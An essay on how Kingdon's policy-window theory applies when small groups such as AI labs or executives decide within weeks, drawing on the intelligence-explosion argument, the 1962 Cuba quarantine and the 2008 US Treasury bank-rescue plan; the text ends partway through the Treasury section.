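# Policy windows when AI companies and government executives decide within weeks

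## What a policy window is, and why fast AI decisions test the idea

A policy window is a short period in which advocates of a measure can link it to a problem and get decision-makers to consider it seriously. The American political scientist John Kingdon set out the standard version of the idea in 1984 in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, a book about why the US federal government takes up some issues and ignores others. He drew on interviews with more than 240 participants in federal policymaking, most of them in health and transport, according to Mucciaroni's handbook chapter on the theory. Scholars now call his theory the multiple streams framework and apply it well beyond the US federal government. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis count over 30,000 citations of the book and report that the cases in articles from 2014 to 2022 covered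 66 countries.

Kingdon studied a government in which issues rise slowly, many people have a say and Congress usually votes at the end. But a chief executive, a handful of security officials or conceivably an AI system may settle some of the largest choices about advanced AI within days or weeks. Whether anything like a policy window exists in those conditions depends on which parts of Kingdon's account require a legislature like Congress and which require only busy people facing an unclear problem.

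### Three streams

Kingdon described policymaking as three processes, which he called streams, each moving at its own speed and involving mostly different people. He thought the textbook sequence, in which officials notice a problem, civil servants draw up options and somebody picks the best one, got the timing wrong. Attention shifts quickly from issue to issue, while a workable measure takes far longer to design, so the measure usually has to exist before anybody important looks for it.

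The problem stream consists of the conditions that compete for officials' attention. Statistics, complaints about existing programmes and sudden events such as accidents all draw attention to a condition, but its size does not determine how much attention it gets. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) gives the example of tobacco, which people have understood over five decades as a source of jobs and tax revenue, as a harmful product that adults may legally choose, and as part of a public-health epidemic. Each view implies a different remedy. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) reports the policy scholar Thomas Birkland's finding that shocking events do not open policy windows automatically. Much depends on existing public interest, how clear the causes are and whether organised groups are ready to use the moment.

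In the policy stream, specialists work on remedies. They are congressional staff, budget and planning officials, academics and interest-group analysts, and they try their ideas out on each other over lunch, in papers and at hearings. Kingdon called this a "policy primeval soup", in which proposals evolve as one person after another takes them up and changes them. The survivors pass several tests, which Cairney and Zahariadis list:

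- Technical feasibility: would the measure work if somebody carried it out? When Zahariadis compared privatisation in three European countries, this was less of an obstacle for British telecoms than for British rail.
- Fit with the values of the specialists themselves.
- A tolerable cost, which often leaves a slimmer version than the one its author wanted.
- Likely acceptance by the public, or by the part of the public that matters for the issue.
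- A reasonable chance that elected politicians will be receptive.

The politics stream supplies the motive to act. Elections, a new administration, pressure campaigns and shifts in what politicians take to be the national mood can turn a measure that was hopeless a year earlier into an attractive one. They can also defeat a measure that specialists have agreed on for a decade.

Policy changes when somebody joins the three streams, which Kingdon called coupling. The people who do this are policy entrepreneurs, who may be politicians, lobbyists, officials or academics, and who put their time and standing into getting a proposal adopted. *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process* (Hemesath and Wenzelburger, 2026) describes the two kinds of coupling usually distinguished. In "consequential" coupling, an entrepreneur attaches a worked-out remedy to a problem that already alarms policymakers.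 In "doctrinal" coupling, the entrepreneur starts with a favourite remedy and uses a political moment, such as a change of government, to promote it.

Some policy windows open on a timetable, as with elections, and others open without notice after a crisis or an accident. In a quantitative study of Canadian politics, Michael Howlett found that elections were the most frequent source of windows. According to the summary of Kingdon in the Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, a window closes when the problem seems fixed, the crisis passes, a key person leaves, people conclude that nothing will come of it, or no single alternative emerges. Later scholars split the window into an agenda window, in which an issue can win attention, and a decision window, in which a particular measure can pass.

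### Short windows, long preparation

A policy window is brief, and the work that makes it usable happens years earlier. Kingdon called this work softening up, which means slowly getting specialists and officials used to an idea before anyone needs it. Cairney (2018), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, writes that a major change takes years or decades. By the time a window opens, Kingdon wrote, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch". Advocates therefore "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". Crossley (2022), in *The opening of a policy window*, quotes a policy analyst interviewed by Kingdon who compared such people to surfers who have to be ready to paddle before the big wave comes.

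There are short cuts, though Cairney is cautious about how often they work. A government can import a measure that another country has already debated, or advocates can move an issue to a friendlier venue. In his example, campaigners in Scotland recast a ban on smoking in public places as a matter of public health, which the Scottish Parliament controlled, rather than health and safety, which Westminster controlled. Cairney at first expected many more such moves, but he saw no other example in ten years. Imported measures also have a patchy record. Most countries signed up to the same international package on tobacco control, but very few had the conditions at home to adopt it.

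Having an idea ready is also less useful than having a specific measure ready. British governments warmly endorsed "prevention", meaning a shift from reactive public services to earlier help, but Cairney and colleagues found that the commitment was often too vague to put into practice simply. The moment passed with broad agreement but little specific to carry out. This matters for any claim that somebody "had a plan" when a window opened, because the plan could have been a principle, a memo or a draft order ready to sign, and these differ greatly in how quickly they can be carried out.

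### Six assumptions, and which of them need Congress

Kingdon took much of his framework from the garbage can model, a 1972 theory of how disorderly organisations make choices. DeLeo and colleagues list six assumptions that come with it, some of which depend more on Washington than others.

The first is ambiguity, which means that people can reasonably read the same situation in several ways and more information does not settle which reading is right. Uncertainty, by contrast, is a lack of facts, so better information would help. Tobacco remained ambiguous long after its health effects were well known. Ambiguity does not require a legislature, and Cairney and Zahariadis count it among the "universal" parts of the framework.

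The second assumption, also treated as universal, is that time is limited. Policymakers choose before they have searched all the options or understood the likely effects. In the Washington Kingdon described, other issues limit the time, because the federal government deals with almost everything and attention soon moves on. In a fast AI decision, the event itself may set the deadline, for instance if a company must release or withhold a model by Friday. The assumption then holds more strongly than Kingdon's theory requires, for a reason he did not have in mind.

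Third, people's preferences are often unclear even to themselves until they have to choose. This probably holds for individuals anywhere, but it is easier to assume of a body with hundreds of members than of a chief executive with a settled view. The assumption therefore depends to some extent on the decision-maker being a legislature.

The fourth is what Cohen, March and Olsen called "unclear technology", where "technology" means an organisation's own procedures. Members know their own jobs but have only a loose grasp of how the whole organisation turns effort into results. The model was developed with universities in mind, so it doesn't require a parliament. It should apply to any institution facing a kind of decision it has never handled before.

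The fifth assumption, that participants change, depends heavily on a slow public agenda. During two years of work on a bill, staff leave, members lose their seats and new lobbies arrive. When a decision takes six days, the gradual turnover that Kingdon observed has little time to occur, and most of the people involved at the start are still involved at the end. A small group can still change if someone deliberately brings people in or shuts them out.

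The sixth is that the streams run independently, which depends on the US constitution more than the others do. Cairney explains the separation partly by the size of the federal system and partly by its division of roles, which lets a president raise an issue while other people write the remedies. He also cites a study of schools policy in Texas in which key people took part in all three streams. Signé reports a similar argument about large technology companies, which Khanal and colleagues call "super policy entrepreneurs" because they promote problems, offer solutions and mobilise political support at once. If the same five people name the problem, write the remedy and approve it, they may couple the streams in a single meeting.

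Softening up also assumes a legislature. Kingdon's proposals had to become acceptable to a large and scattered community because many of its members could amend or block them, and his last survival test explicitly mentions elected decision-makers. If a small group can act alone, a proposal may need to satisfy only that group. That would make preparation quicker but also riskier, because years of persuading everyone else might not help.

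### The case for preparing before an intelligence explosion

The argument that AI will force such decisions assumes that AI will make technology advance much faster. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. An intelligence explosion here means a period in which AI does most AI research and so sharply speeds up its own progress.

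MacAskill and Moorhouse start from growth rates as of early 2025. The computing power available for running AI models was rising about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of given ability was falling about tenfold a year. Together, these trends allow about 25 times as much AI work each year as the year before, or growth of 2,400 per cent, while human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. AI's growth barely affects total research effort while AI does a tiny share of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI's share will likely match the human share within two decades, and possibly much sooner. Total research effort would then start to grow at a rate closer to AI's.

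Research progress grows more slowly than research effort, because easy discoveries run out and researchers duplicate each other's work. Allowing for both, they estimate that fitting a century of progress into a decade requires total research effort to rise at least 600-fold, roughly doubling every year. They then raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to account for slow experiments and scarce laboratories. In their conservative scenario, training runs stop growing and there is no self-reinforcing loop in AI software, but effort still grows fivefold a year. Over ten years, that is about a ten-million-fold increase, a thousand times what they estimate is needed.

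The argument is weakest in its allowance for experiments. A thousandfold margin is ample if the need for laboratories and machines only makes each unit of thinking less productive, but not if it limits progress however much thinking is done. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress is an average across fields, so a standstill in medicine or particle physics would not prevent a century's progress elsewhere, and that abundant AI labour would get far more out of each experiment. This reply is most convincing for mathematics, computer science and anything researchers can simulate. AI research falls largely in that group, so a reader who doubts the claim about technology as a whole could still accept a version of it for AI.

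They illustrate what such a pace would do to decisions by imagining the years from 1925 to 2025 compressed into a single decade. In that timeline, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926 and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to choose his response to the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real deliberations, wrote afterwards that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

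Speeding up causes trouble when some things stay slow. If everything sped up equally, the same events would happen in less time. But people still need to sleep, read and argue, and institutions still follow set schedules. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration must announce an advisory committee meeting at least 15 days ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest this rule may partly explain why a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results.

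The arithmetic is a single multiplication. If technology moves at *k* times its usual pace, a procedure that takes time *t* spans *k* × *t* of ordinary technical change. With *k* = 10:

| Procedure or period | Calendar time | Technical change it spans |
|---|---|---|
| Public notice of a meeting | 15 days | 5 months |
| Passing a bill | 18 months | 15 years |
| One presidential term | 4 years | 40 years |
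| Softening up a major reform | 10 years | 100 years |

At that pace, a bill that takes 18 months to pass would face as much technical change as 15 years bring today, roughly the span from the first smartphones to chatbots. To face no more change than an 18-month bill faces now, it would have to pass in about 55 days. The factor of ten is an average over a decade, and the fastest stretch could be well above it. It also covers only technical change. A law about who may give an order goes out of date more slowly than one that specifies an amount of computing power, so the table shows how much a proposal's subject may change before it passes, not that every law would be useless.

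The last row fits Kingdon's theory least well. If softening up began only after the acceleration started, the technology would have changed greatly by the time it finished, so most of it has to happen beforehand. The row above it suggests that when events move too fast for a statute, whoever can act without one would decide in the meantime. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not make that inference in these terms, but it follows fairly directly from their premises.

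They add that some opportunities close before the explosion is under way, so they dispute the view that people can leave everything except AI alignment to later, more capable systems. Rules set now may last. They expect major new agreements on the use of outer space by about 2027, and the previous significant one stood nearly unchanged for almost 60 years. Treaties take years to negotiate, and most officials and chief executives in office when the explosion starts will stay in their posts. Some bargains are also possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead.

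Their example of such a bargain is an agreement between the United States and China to share the benefits of superintelligence. Suppose the weaker side has a one-in-five chance of winning everything, and suppose, purely for illustration, that the value of resources grows with their square root. A guaranteed fifth is then worth √0.2, or about 0.45 of the whole's value, while the gamble is worth 0.2. The stronger side gains too, since a guaranteed four-fifths is worth 0.89 and its four-in-five chance of winning everything is worth 0.8, so both should sign. After one side has won, it has no reason to agree, because it would be giving up part of what it already has.

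"Window" means something different in this argument than it did for Kingdon. His windows open when a problem gets attention, whereas the opportunities in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* are open now, while few decision-makers are paying attention, and close as the stakes become obvious. By Kingdon's reasoning, policymakers will rarely consider a remedy for a problem that nobody yet recognises. A proposal for the intelligence explosion therefore has to be adopted early as a solution to some other problem, or be fully worked out and wait for a short window once the explosion is under way. For proposals that wait, it might help to agree in advance, as MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest, on a trigger point that marks the start of the explosion, such as AI having automated half the labour of machine-learning researchers. Otherwise, a run of modest advances could pass without anyone raising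 the alarm.

How much anyone can prepare is open to doubt. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that many of the challenges of a compressed century would have been close to unforeseeable in 1925, even to somebody trying hard. Hemesath and Wenzelburger raise a related difficulty for Kingdon. They argue that when knowledge is very scarce, a shocking event can open a window even though no remedy has been worked out, and policymakers act anyway, using a simple rule such as the precautionary principle. Their argument is theoretical, and they offer it as a source of hypotheses to test. If they are right, policymakers who have no prepared proposal will still make a decision, based on whatever rule of thumb they happen to hold.

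### Five questions for a fast decision

Two terms help in judging whether a particular decision involved a policy window and whether preparation affected it. The deciding group is whoever actually makes the choice, even if the formal rules assign it to someone else, and it may include AI systems. A prepared proposal is a measure that someone worked out before the event that made it relevant. It can take the form of a memo, a draft law, a company rule or an instruction to an AI system.

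1. Who decided, and how long after the alarm? The answer identifies the audience that a proposal had to reach and the time anyone had to reach it. The clock should start when the deciding group learned of the problem, which may be well before the public did.
2. Was more than one option open? If law, money or physical fact left a single course, there was a deadline but no window, and the best-prepared alternative could not have won.
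3. Which options were on hand, and who had written them? Kingdon would expect the chosen measure to have a history. A measure that somebody invented in the room counts against him, or at least in favour of Hemesath and Wenzelburger.
4. Who carried them to the deciding group? A good proposal in a published report and the same proposal in the hands of a trusted adviser may have very different prospects, and in a small group there may be only one or two people who can play the entrepreneur.
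5. Was the choice later revised? Hemesath and Wenzelburger expect decisions made with little knowledge to be vulnerable to new findings. A quick reversal may mean that the first choice was a stopgap, in which case a proposal that arrived too late for the first meeting could still be in time for the second.

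## How the theory fares where no legislature decides

Kingdon drew on the theory in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (1972), which Cohen, March and Olsen based on seven studies of how universities make decisions. They called organisations "organised anarchies" if they had unclear preferences, unclear technology and "fluid participation", meaning that people come and go. They thought almost any organisation fits this description partly and some of the time, so the question for a company or a White House is how much of it applies, and when.

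### The garbage can and what the simulation found

In the garbage can model, problems, solutions, participants and "choice opportunities" reach an organisation more or less separately. A choice opportunity is an occasion when people expect the organisation to decide something, such as whether to sign a contract or hire somebody. It is called a garbage can because participants throw into it whatever problems and solutions they have at the time. Solutions often arrive before the problems they solve. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a computer, which somebody is already promoting when the payroll department turns out to have a use for one.

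They turned this into a small computer simulation with ten people, ten choices, twenty problems and twenty time periods. Each problem requires a fixed amount of work. The organisation makes a choice once the people working on it have done the work required by all the problems attached to it. In every period, each person and each problem moves to the available choice closest to completion.

Suppose two problems, each needing 2.2 units of work, are attached to one choice, and all ten people work on it. Together they supply 3.3 useful units a period, so they solve both problems and make the choice in the second period. Cohen and colleagues call this a decision by "resolution", the only kind that solves a problem. If both problems instead move to another choice after the first period, the original choice needs no more work, and the organisation makes it at once without having solved either problem.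 This is a decision by "flight". A decision by "oversight" happens when people make a choice quickly, before any problem is attached to it.

Over 324 simulated situations, the organisation left on average one of its ten choices unmade, but 12.3 of its twenty problems unsolved. People supplied 66 useful units of work in each run, which was enough to solve every problem, since that took 22, 44 or 66 units depending on the setting. About 40 per cent of choices resolved a problem. In organisations with a hierarchy, important choices were less likely to resolve problems than minor ones. Among choices that came up early, 86 per cent of the important ones were made by flight or oversight, against 54 per cent of the unimportant ones.

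Two of the settings bear on a frontier lab, and one is which problems people may raise at which decision. When any problem could attach to any choice, 26 per cent of choices resolved a problem, compared with 58 per cent when each choice could take only two particular problems. Under that restriction, though, problems waited longer for attention and decisions usually took longer. A meeting about releasing a model is close to the open arrangement if people can raise security, revenue, a rival's launch and users' safety there. A company rule that ties a given danger to a given decision moves the lab towards the restricted arrangement, presumably with the same delays.

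The other setting is how much time senior people have. In one version of the simulated hierarchy, only the top person may make the most important choice. That person is also the busiest, with 0.06 useful units per period. Even the lightest problem needs 1.1 units, which would take more than 18 of the 20 periods. In practice the choice gets made when the problem moves elsewhere. If the top person instead has the most time, at 0.6 useful units per period, the same problem takes two periods. Cohen and colleagues did not apply this to emergencies, but an emergency more or less clears the chief executive's diary. The model therefore gives some reason to expect leaders to deal with a problem more directly in a crisis than in an important routine decision, as long as the crisis brings few other problems with it.

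A frontier lab only partly fits the original description of an organised anarchy. Its researchers work partly by trial and error and cannot fully predict what a new model will do. It pursues safety, revenue and a lead over its rivals, with no agreed way to trade them off. But staff cannot come and go freely from the chief executive's emergency meetings. The lab as a whole may be an organised anarchy on most days, while the group that makes its decisions is much less like one.

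The simulation's numbers illustrate a mechanism and are poor evidence about real organisations. *Recycling the Garbage Can* (Bendor, Moe and Shotts, 2001) reran the program and found its simulated people and problems moving in lockstep, very unlike the loose, accidental process the theory describes in words. *Relining the garbage can of organizational decision-making* (Glynn, Greve and Rao, 2020) rebuilt the model with problems, people and solutions arriving in queues and meeting at random. In this version, requiring a manager's approval made the amount of problem-solving more variable, which would matter in a company where everything important needs one person's signature.

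### Parliaments and autocracies

Kingdon took American institutions as given, so scholars who applied his framework to other countries had to work out which parts depended on those institutions. Bolukbasi and Yıldırım (2022), in *Institutions in the politics of policy change*, argue that institutions determine "who can play" in each stream. People in the executive have the advantage in defining problems where power is concentrated and few bodies can block a decision, but small outside groups can compete with them where power is divided. Informal rules matter as much as formal ones, so two countries with similar constitutions may make policy quite differently. By the same reasoning, a lab's charter would not fully show who can get a proposal heard there.

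Autocracy is the hardest test of the framework so far. In *Travelling Far and Wide*, Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer (2022) ask whether it works in countries without contested elections, where a small group decides most things and often censors the press. They think it does, with adjustments, and offer 16 hypotheses for other researchers to test.

Herweg and colleagues keep nearly all the theory's basic assumptions when they apply it to autocracies. An autocrat certainly wants to stay in power but often has no fixed view about which policy would achieve that. An official ideology narrows the choice less than one might expect, because people can present many different proposals as fitting it. Centralisation also makes time scarcer, since the same few people have to decide everything. Herweg and colleagues conclude that when few people decide, their preferences are more likely to be unclear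 and open to influence. This is a fair objection to the idea that only a large legislature has unclear preferences, though it is stronger for a ruler with a whole country to run than for a chief executive who has thought about AI for fifteen years.

The changes they make concern who has access and whose approval counts. The last column below extends them to a frontier lab by analogy.

| Part of the framework | Kingdon's Washington | Autocracies | Possible counterpart in a lab |
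|---|---|---|---|
| Who raises a problem | Officials, academics, journalists, interest groups | Mostly officials and people close to the leader | Senior staff and trusted advisers |
| Main test for a proposal | Several, including cost, feasibility and public acceptance | Whether the leader is likely to approve | Whether the chief executive is likely to approve |
| Mood that matters | The public's | That of the people who keep the leader in power | That of the board, investors and key researchers |
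| What opens a window | Crises, elections, changes in national mood | Threats to the regime, new leaders, new members of the inner circle | Threats to the company, new executives |

In a democracy, specialists may keep working on a proposal the current government dislikes, because the next one might want it. In an autocracy, a change of government is unlikely, so they may abandon a proposal if they expect the leader to disapprove. Conversely, Herweg and colleagues expect a leader's pet project to reach the agenda even if it is unaffordable or unworkable. They also borrow the idea of "commissioning", in which the leader picks an option first and its author then campaigns for it, so someone who saw only the campaign would probably credit the author instead of the leader.

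Their first hypothesis concerns bad news. Officials readily report a flood, but they have little reason to report a failure caused by the leader's own policy, and in a censored country they may be able to hide it. This is perhaps the easiest of the 16 hypotheses to apply to a company, because it requires only that people worry about their careers, not that they fear secret police. Other parts of the theory apply poorly, because a lab's staff can resign and talk to reporters, the lab is subject to the courts, and its board may be able to dismiss the chief executive.

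Herweg and colleagues only sketch what happens after an issue reaches the agenda, because formal institutions matter more at that stage and autocracies organise lawmaking too differently for a single set of hypotheses to cover them. They reject the assumption that whatever reaches the agenda passes unchanged. Amendments to draft laws are surprisingly common in autocracies and result mainly from disagreement within the ruling elite. Legislators act as proxies for rivals in that elite who had too little time to settle their differences before the bill was introduced.

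### Agenda windows and decision windows

Kingdon set out to explain how issues reach the agenda. In *Kingdon à la Carte*, Howlett, McConnell and Perl criticize later writers for applying his account to all of policymaking without asking what happens to the streams once an issue is on the agenda, including whether one of them ends or new ones join.

Scholars usually divide the policy window into an agenda window and a decision window. Success in the agenda window opens the decision window, in which a "political entrepreneur", normally an elected official such as a minister, gathers votes through package deals, concessions and manipulation. Herweg and colleagues expect a proposal to pass without amendment if a majority already supported it in the agenda window and no one else has to consent.

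A president with standing authority and a few advisers is the extreme case of that hypothesis. Nobody else has to agree, so there are no votes to assemble, and the group may take up an issue and settle it the same day. But agreeing that an issue is serious is still a separate task from writing an order that a ship's captain can follow, and those who lost the argument about whether to act can reopen it as an argument about wording. If Herweg and colleagues are right about autocracies, disagreement at the top should appear when the group works out the order.

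Part of the decision window may also come after the decision, because other bodies may have to ratify the measure, pay for it or obey it. Each of those steps gives opponents another chance to oppose it. A legislature has to consent before a measure is adopted, but a small group with standing authority can act first and seek consent afterwards. This favours measures that the group can defend later or withdraw.

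### The quarantine of Cuba, October 1962

Foreign and security policy is a good place to look for decisions made without a legislature. Scholars have used the framework to study US foreign policy, as Howlett and colleagues note, and more recently British counter-terrorism. The Cuban missile crisis is especially useful because the government has released many of the working papers.

President Kennedy learned on 16 October 1962 that the Soviet Union was installing medium-range missiles in Cuba. Six days later he announced a naval "quarantine", under which the US Navy would stop ships bringing offensive weapons to the island. Kennedy and a small group of advisers, later known as ExComm, chose the quarantine over several other options, including an air strike and an invasion. Much of what they debated dated from before the crisis, though most accounts explain the outcome by the debate itself.

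The armed forces already had contingency plans for air strikes on Cuba, an invasion and a blockade, but the invasion plans were slow to carry out. OPLAN 314, a combined landing from sea and air, required 18 days of preparation. A variant, OPLAN 316, could put airborne troops into Cuba within five days but built up the rest of the force more gradually. The State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meeting, October 15* show Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and the Joint Chiefs of Staff worrying about the delay the day before Kennedy heard about the missiles. One participant objected that the country could not do nothing for 18 days while the enemy prepared and world pressure grew. Another said that a Marine force on the West Coast would need 20 days' notice and an 18-day voyage. They agreed to give the President two alternatives, which censors have removed from the released notes.

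Government lawyers had been studying a blockade for 21 months. Five days after President Kennedy's inauguration, Robert Kramer of the Justice Department answered a request from Attorney General Robert Kennedy with the memorandum now published as the Office of Legal Counsel's *Authority of the President to Blockade Cuba* (1961). Kramer wrote that a blockade ordinarily required a state of war, and none existed. The government could "conceivably" justify one as a necessary measure of defence, but he did not know of facts that would support the claim. The memorandum did not mention missiles, so officials were discussing the remedy well before the government attached it to that problem.

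The next memorandum was much more useful to anyone who wanted to act. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Authority Under International Law to Take Action* (1962), dated 30 August, covers what the United States could do if Soviet missile bases appeared in Cuba. Norbert Schlei, who by then held Kramer's old post, wrote it and concluded that international law would permit force. He advised that the government should first go to the Organization of American States (OAS), the regional body to which it belonged, if time allowed, and use no more force than necessary. He suggested that a presidential statement might name "total blockade" or "visit and search" (stopping ships to inspect them) as appropriate responses.

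By the end of August, the lawyers had defined a trigger for action, a range of lawful responses that included a blockade, a duty to consult if possible, and a limit on force. They did this seven weeks before Kennedy needed it because Schlei was helping to draft a possible public warning to Moscow and Havana.

Schlei argued in his covering note that there were strong reasons to withhold the statement until the President was ready to act. If the government raised the subject and nothing followed, other countries might get used to the idea of Soviet missiles in Cuba, and it would become harder to create the sense of urgency needed for approval in the OAS. This argument may surprise Kingdon's readers, who would expect early discussion to soften people up by getting them used to a remedy.

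His legal argument relied on the Monroe Doctrine, the long-standing American claim to keep outside powers out of the Western Hemisphere, which he treated as a regional exception to the usual limits on self-defence. The next day, Rostow (1962), in *Memorandum From the Counselor of the Department of State*, told the President's national security adviser that a clear legal basis might be crucial to any move but that the "raw Monroe Doctrine" was not the best one. Rostow preferred the Rio Treaty, the hemisphere's mutual defence pact.

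The Office of Legal Counsel's *Legal and Practical Consequences of a Blockade of Cuba* (1962), the last of the legal papers, is an unsigned memorandum found in the office's files and dated 19 October, during the crisis itself. Its author thought the President could order a blockade without further action by Congress. He found self-defence a difficult argument, because the United Nations Charter refers to an armed attack. He thought it easier to argue that the United States was acting in an emergency on behalf of the regional organisation and would promptly ask it to ratify the step. This argument worked for a blockade, which the government could lift if the organisation refused, but it would have been hard to sustain for an assault on the island. He also dismissed the old rule that a blockade requires a war, which had troubled Kramer, as "utterly tautological".

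It is not certain how Schlei's August work reached the meeting on 19 October, but the evidence points more to two men who attended than to the document itself. The October memorandum cites neither of the earlier opinions, and the editors of the published version take this as a sign that it did not come from the Justice Department. They think Leonard Meeker of the State Department may have written it, perhaps after consulting Nicholas Katzenbach, the deputy attorney general. Schlei's memorandum may never have been presented there. But Robert Kennedy, who had asked for it, attended the meeting, as did Katzenbach, who spoke first and said that the President had ample authority to take any military measures needed. Schlei's covering note records that he had gone over the August memorandum with "Nick", almost certainly Katzenbach.

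Some advisers supported a blockade. The National Security Archive (2012), which published Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric's notes, says he favored less forceful options such as a blockade. On 18 October he was already writing about a possible final agreement.

The Kennedy administration improvised parts of the blockade. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Naval Quarantine of Cuba, 1962*, officials called the measure a "limited sea blockade" until 22 October, the day of the speech, when they renamed it a "quarantine". The new name sounded less like war. The proclamation, which Kennedy planned to sign the next day, also included a grace period before enforcement. Despite the contingency plans, the Atlantic commander needed new orders. On 22 October the Joint Chiefs told him to prepare for the blockade in a six-page telegram, according to the document list in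 the State Department's *October 1962*.

Congress had practically no decision window. At noon on 22 October, the White House asked the television networks for airtime. Kennedy met congressional leaders at five o'clock and went on air at seven. The OAS voted to support the measure on 23 October, after the broadcast but before the Navy began to enforce it.

The case favours Kingdon, though by less than a list of the earlier papers would suggest. Preparation alone did not determine the choice, because the invasion had detailed plans too. The blockade offered a combination of advantages: ships could enforce it within days, lawyers had already worked through the objections, and the President could call it off. Kingdon's account does not include reversibility among the tests that proposals must pass, but it may matter a great deal to a small group that acts first and seeks consent later.

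### Does the framework explain anything?

A sceptic could reply that this was bound to work, because blockade is an old naval measure that any admiral would have thought of, and any measure has a history if it is described loosely enough. Critics have made the same complaint about the framework as a whole. Howlett and colleagues warn that confusing a metaphor with a model gets in the way of testable theory. Bendor and colleagues argue that the garbage can theory, in its original verbal form, gave researchers no adequate foundation for scientific progress. Glynn and colleagues describe the theory as "often invoked but rarely studied".

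Applying the framework to new settings makes the worry more pressing. A concept that has to cover both the US Congress and the Chinese Communist Party must become more abstract, and so it rules out less. Herweg and colleagues accept that a balance is needed, but reply that the framework's core elements were general enough to begin with and that they have stated their expectations in a form that evidence could contradict.

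That reply is partly convincing. Some of the 16 hypotheses could turn out to be false. It would count against the framework if researchers found that unaffordable pet projects fared no better than other unaffordable proposals, or that officials reported their leader's failures as readily as they reported floods. Other hypotheses are close to truisms, such as the expectation that proposals stand a better chance when the leader supports them, or that entrepreneurs do better with more access, persistence and negotiating skill. Critics had also objected that the three streams can hardly be independent when an autocrat can control all of them. Herweg and colleagues answer that researchers need only treat the streams *as if* they were independent, which means no observation could now refute this central assumption.

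A usable test of the theory on a small group's decision has to concern the details of the option chosen, not just whether anyone had thought of it before. For the blockade, the useful question is whether anyone before October 1962 had written down the duty to consult the OAS, the limit on force and the argument for acting before ratification. The result for the theory is mixed. Schlei's August memorandum contains the first two. The third, in the form the lawyers favoured during the crisis, seems to date from 19 October, although Schlei had allowed for acting alone if time ran short.

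The other obstacle is getting evidence. Herweg and colleagues worry more about whether outsiders can find out what happens inside autocracies than about whether the framework suits them. Closed groups elsewhere pose a similar problem. Historians can trace the quarantine day by day because the government kept papers and eventually released most of them, but the two alternatives of 15 October are still blacked out.

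### Which assumptions survive in a closed group

The theory's assumption of ambiguity holds fully here. The October memorandum was written with plenty of facts at hand, yet it concluded that whether to speak of a state of war was "largely a political judgment". Officials could rename the blockade a quarantine only because both descriptions were reasonable. The assumption of limited time also holds, since an option that needed 18 days was at a disadvantage however good it was. The quarantine is weak evidence on the assumption of unclear technology, because navies understand blockades.

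The assumption that decision-makers have unclear preferences holds less reliably. Herweg and colleagues argue that an overloaded ruler may have no view on most subjects, but a closed group is likely to include people who already have one. How much a prepared proposal can shape what these people want will depend on whether the subject is new to them.

The streams become less independent once a crisis begins. Kramer, Schlei and the military planners worked on remedies for months while the people at the top mostly attended to other things. During the crisis, the same few men defined the problem, compared the remedies and judged the politics. If the streams are separate at all in such cases, they are separate before the crisis, and the advantage of preparing early comes from that period.

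The assumption of fluid participation does not hold for the group that makes the decision. Herweg and colleagues defend it for large bureaucracies, where junior officials prepare decisions and their attention wanders. In a six-day crisis, however, people take part because someone invited them. Even an outsider with an excellent proposal therefore needs to know one of the participants before the invitations go out.

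Softening up a wide community was not necessary for adoption in this case, since Kennedy needed nobody's vote on 22 October, but it was still necessary for making the measure last. The lawyers chose their argument with the OAS in mind, and the other American governments had to find it tolerable a day later.

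## The US Treasury's emergency bank plan of 2008

Henry Paulson, the US Treasury Secretary during the financial crisis of 2008, needed hundreds of billions of dollars that only Congress could provide, whereas President Kennedy could order the Navy to stop ships without asking Congress. Paulson's staff had listed ways to rescue the banks five months before he asked Congress for the money. Congress then took 15 days to pass a law, and ten days later the Treasury offered the money to the banks in a form Paulson had originally opposed.

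*The Financial Crisis* (Swagel 2009) gives the fullest account. Phillip Swagel was the Treasury's assistant secretary for economic policy and co-wrote the plan. He concedes that his account will look defensive, and the economists Luigi Zingales and René Stulz criticized parts of it in comments printed with the paper.

### Ten pages for an emergency

Soon after he arrived at the Treasury in the summer of 2006, Paulson told his staff to prepare for a financial shock. They considered terrorist attacks, the failure of a large bank and heavy losses at hedge funds, but sketched only broad responses, since the details would depend on the event. In January 2008 Alan Greenspan, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank, or Fed), told Paulson by phone that this might be a once-in-a-century crisis. Neel Kashkari, an aide who was on the call, recalled the conversation in Marketplace's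 *The man in charge of TARP* (2018).

Three members of Paulson's team, Jester, Nason and Norton (2018), in *Bank Capital, Phase 1*, write that he asked staff in February 2008 to work out options with the Fed. The work became urgent in mid-March, when the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed and the Fed financed its sale to a rival. Kashkari and Swagel wrote the resulting memo, the "Break the Glass" Bank Recapitalization Plan, named after a fire alarm behind glass. It went through more than a dozen versions in discussions with the Fed's headquarters and its New York branch. It gave four options:

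- Buy illiquid assets from the banks, mainly mortgage securities that had become hard to sell.
- Leave those assets with the banks but have the government insure them against losses.
- Refinance risky mortgages into government-guaranteed loans, so that fewer borrowers would default and the securities would recover.
- Buy shares in the banks, which would give them more capital to absorb losses.

The first option, buying up the bad assets, came from outside the Treasury. Swagel writes that people in the markets kept telling officials to do it. The memo proposed a $500 billion fund. One estimate at the time put American financial institutions' losses on mortgage securities at $250 billion.

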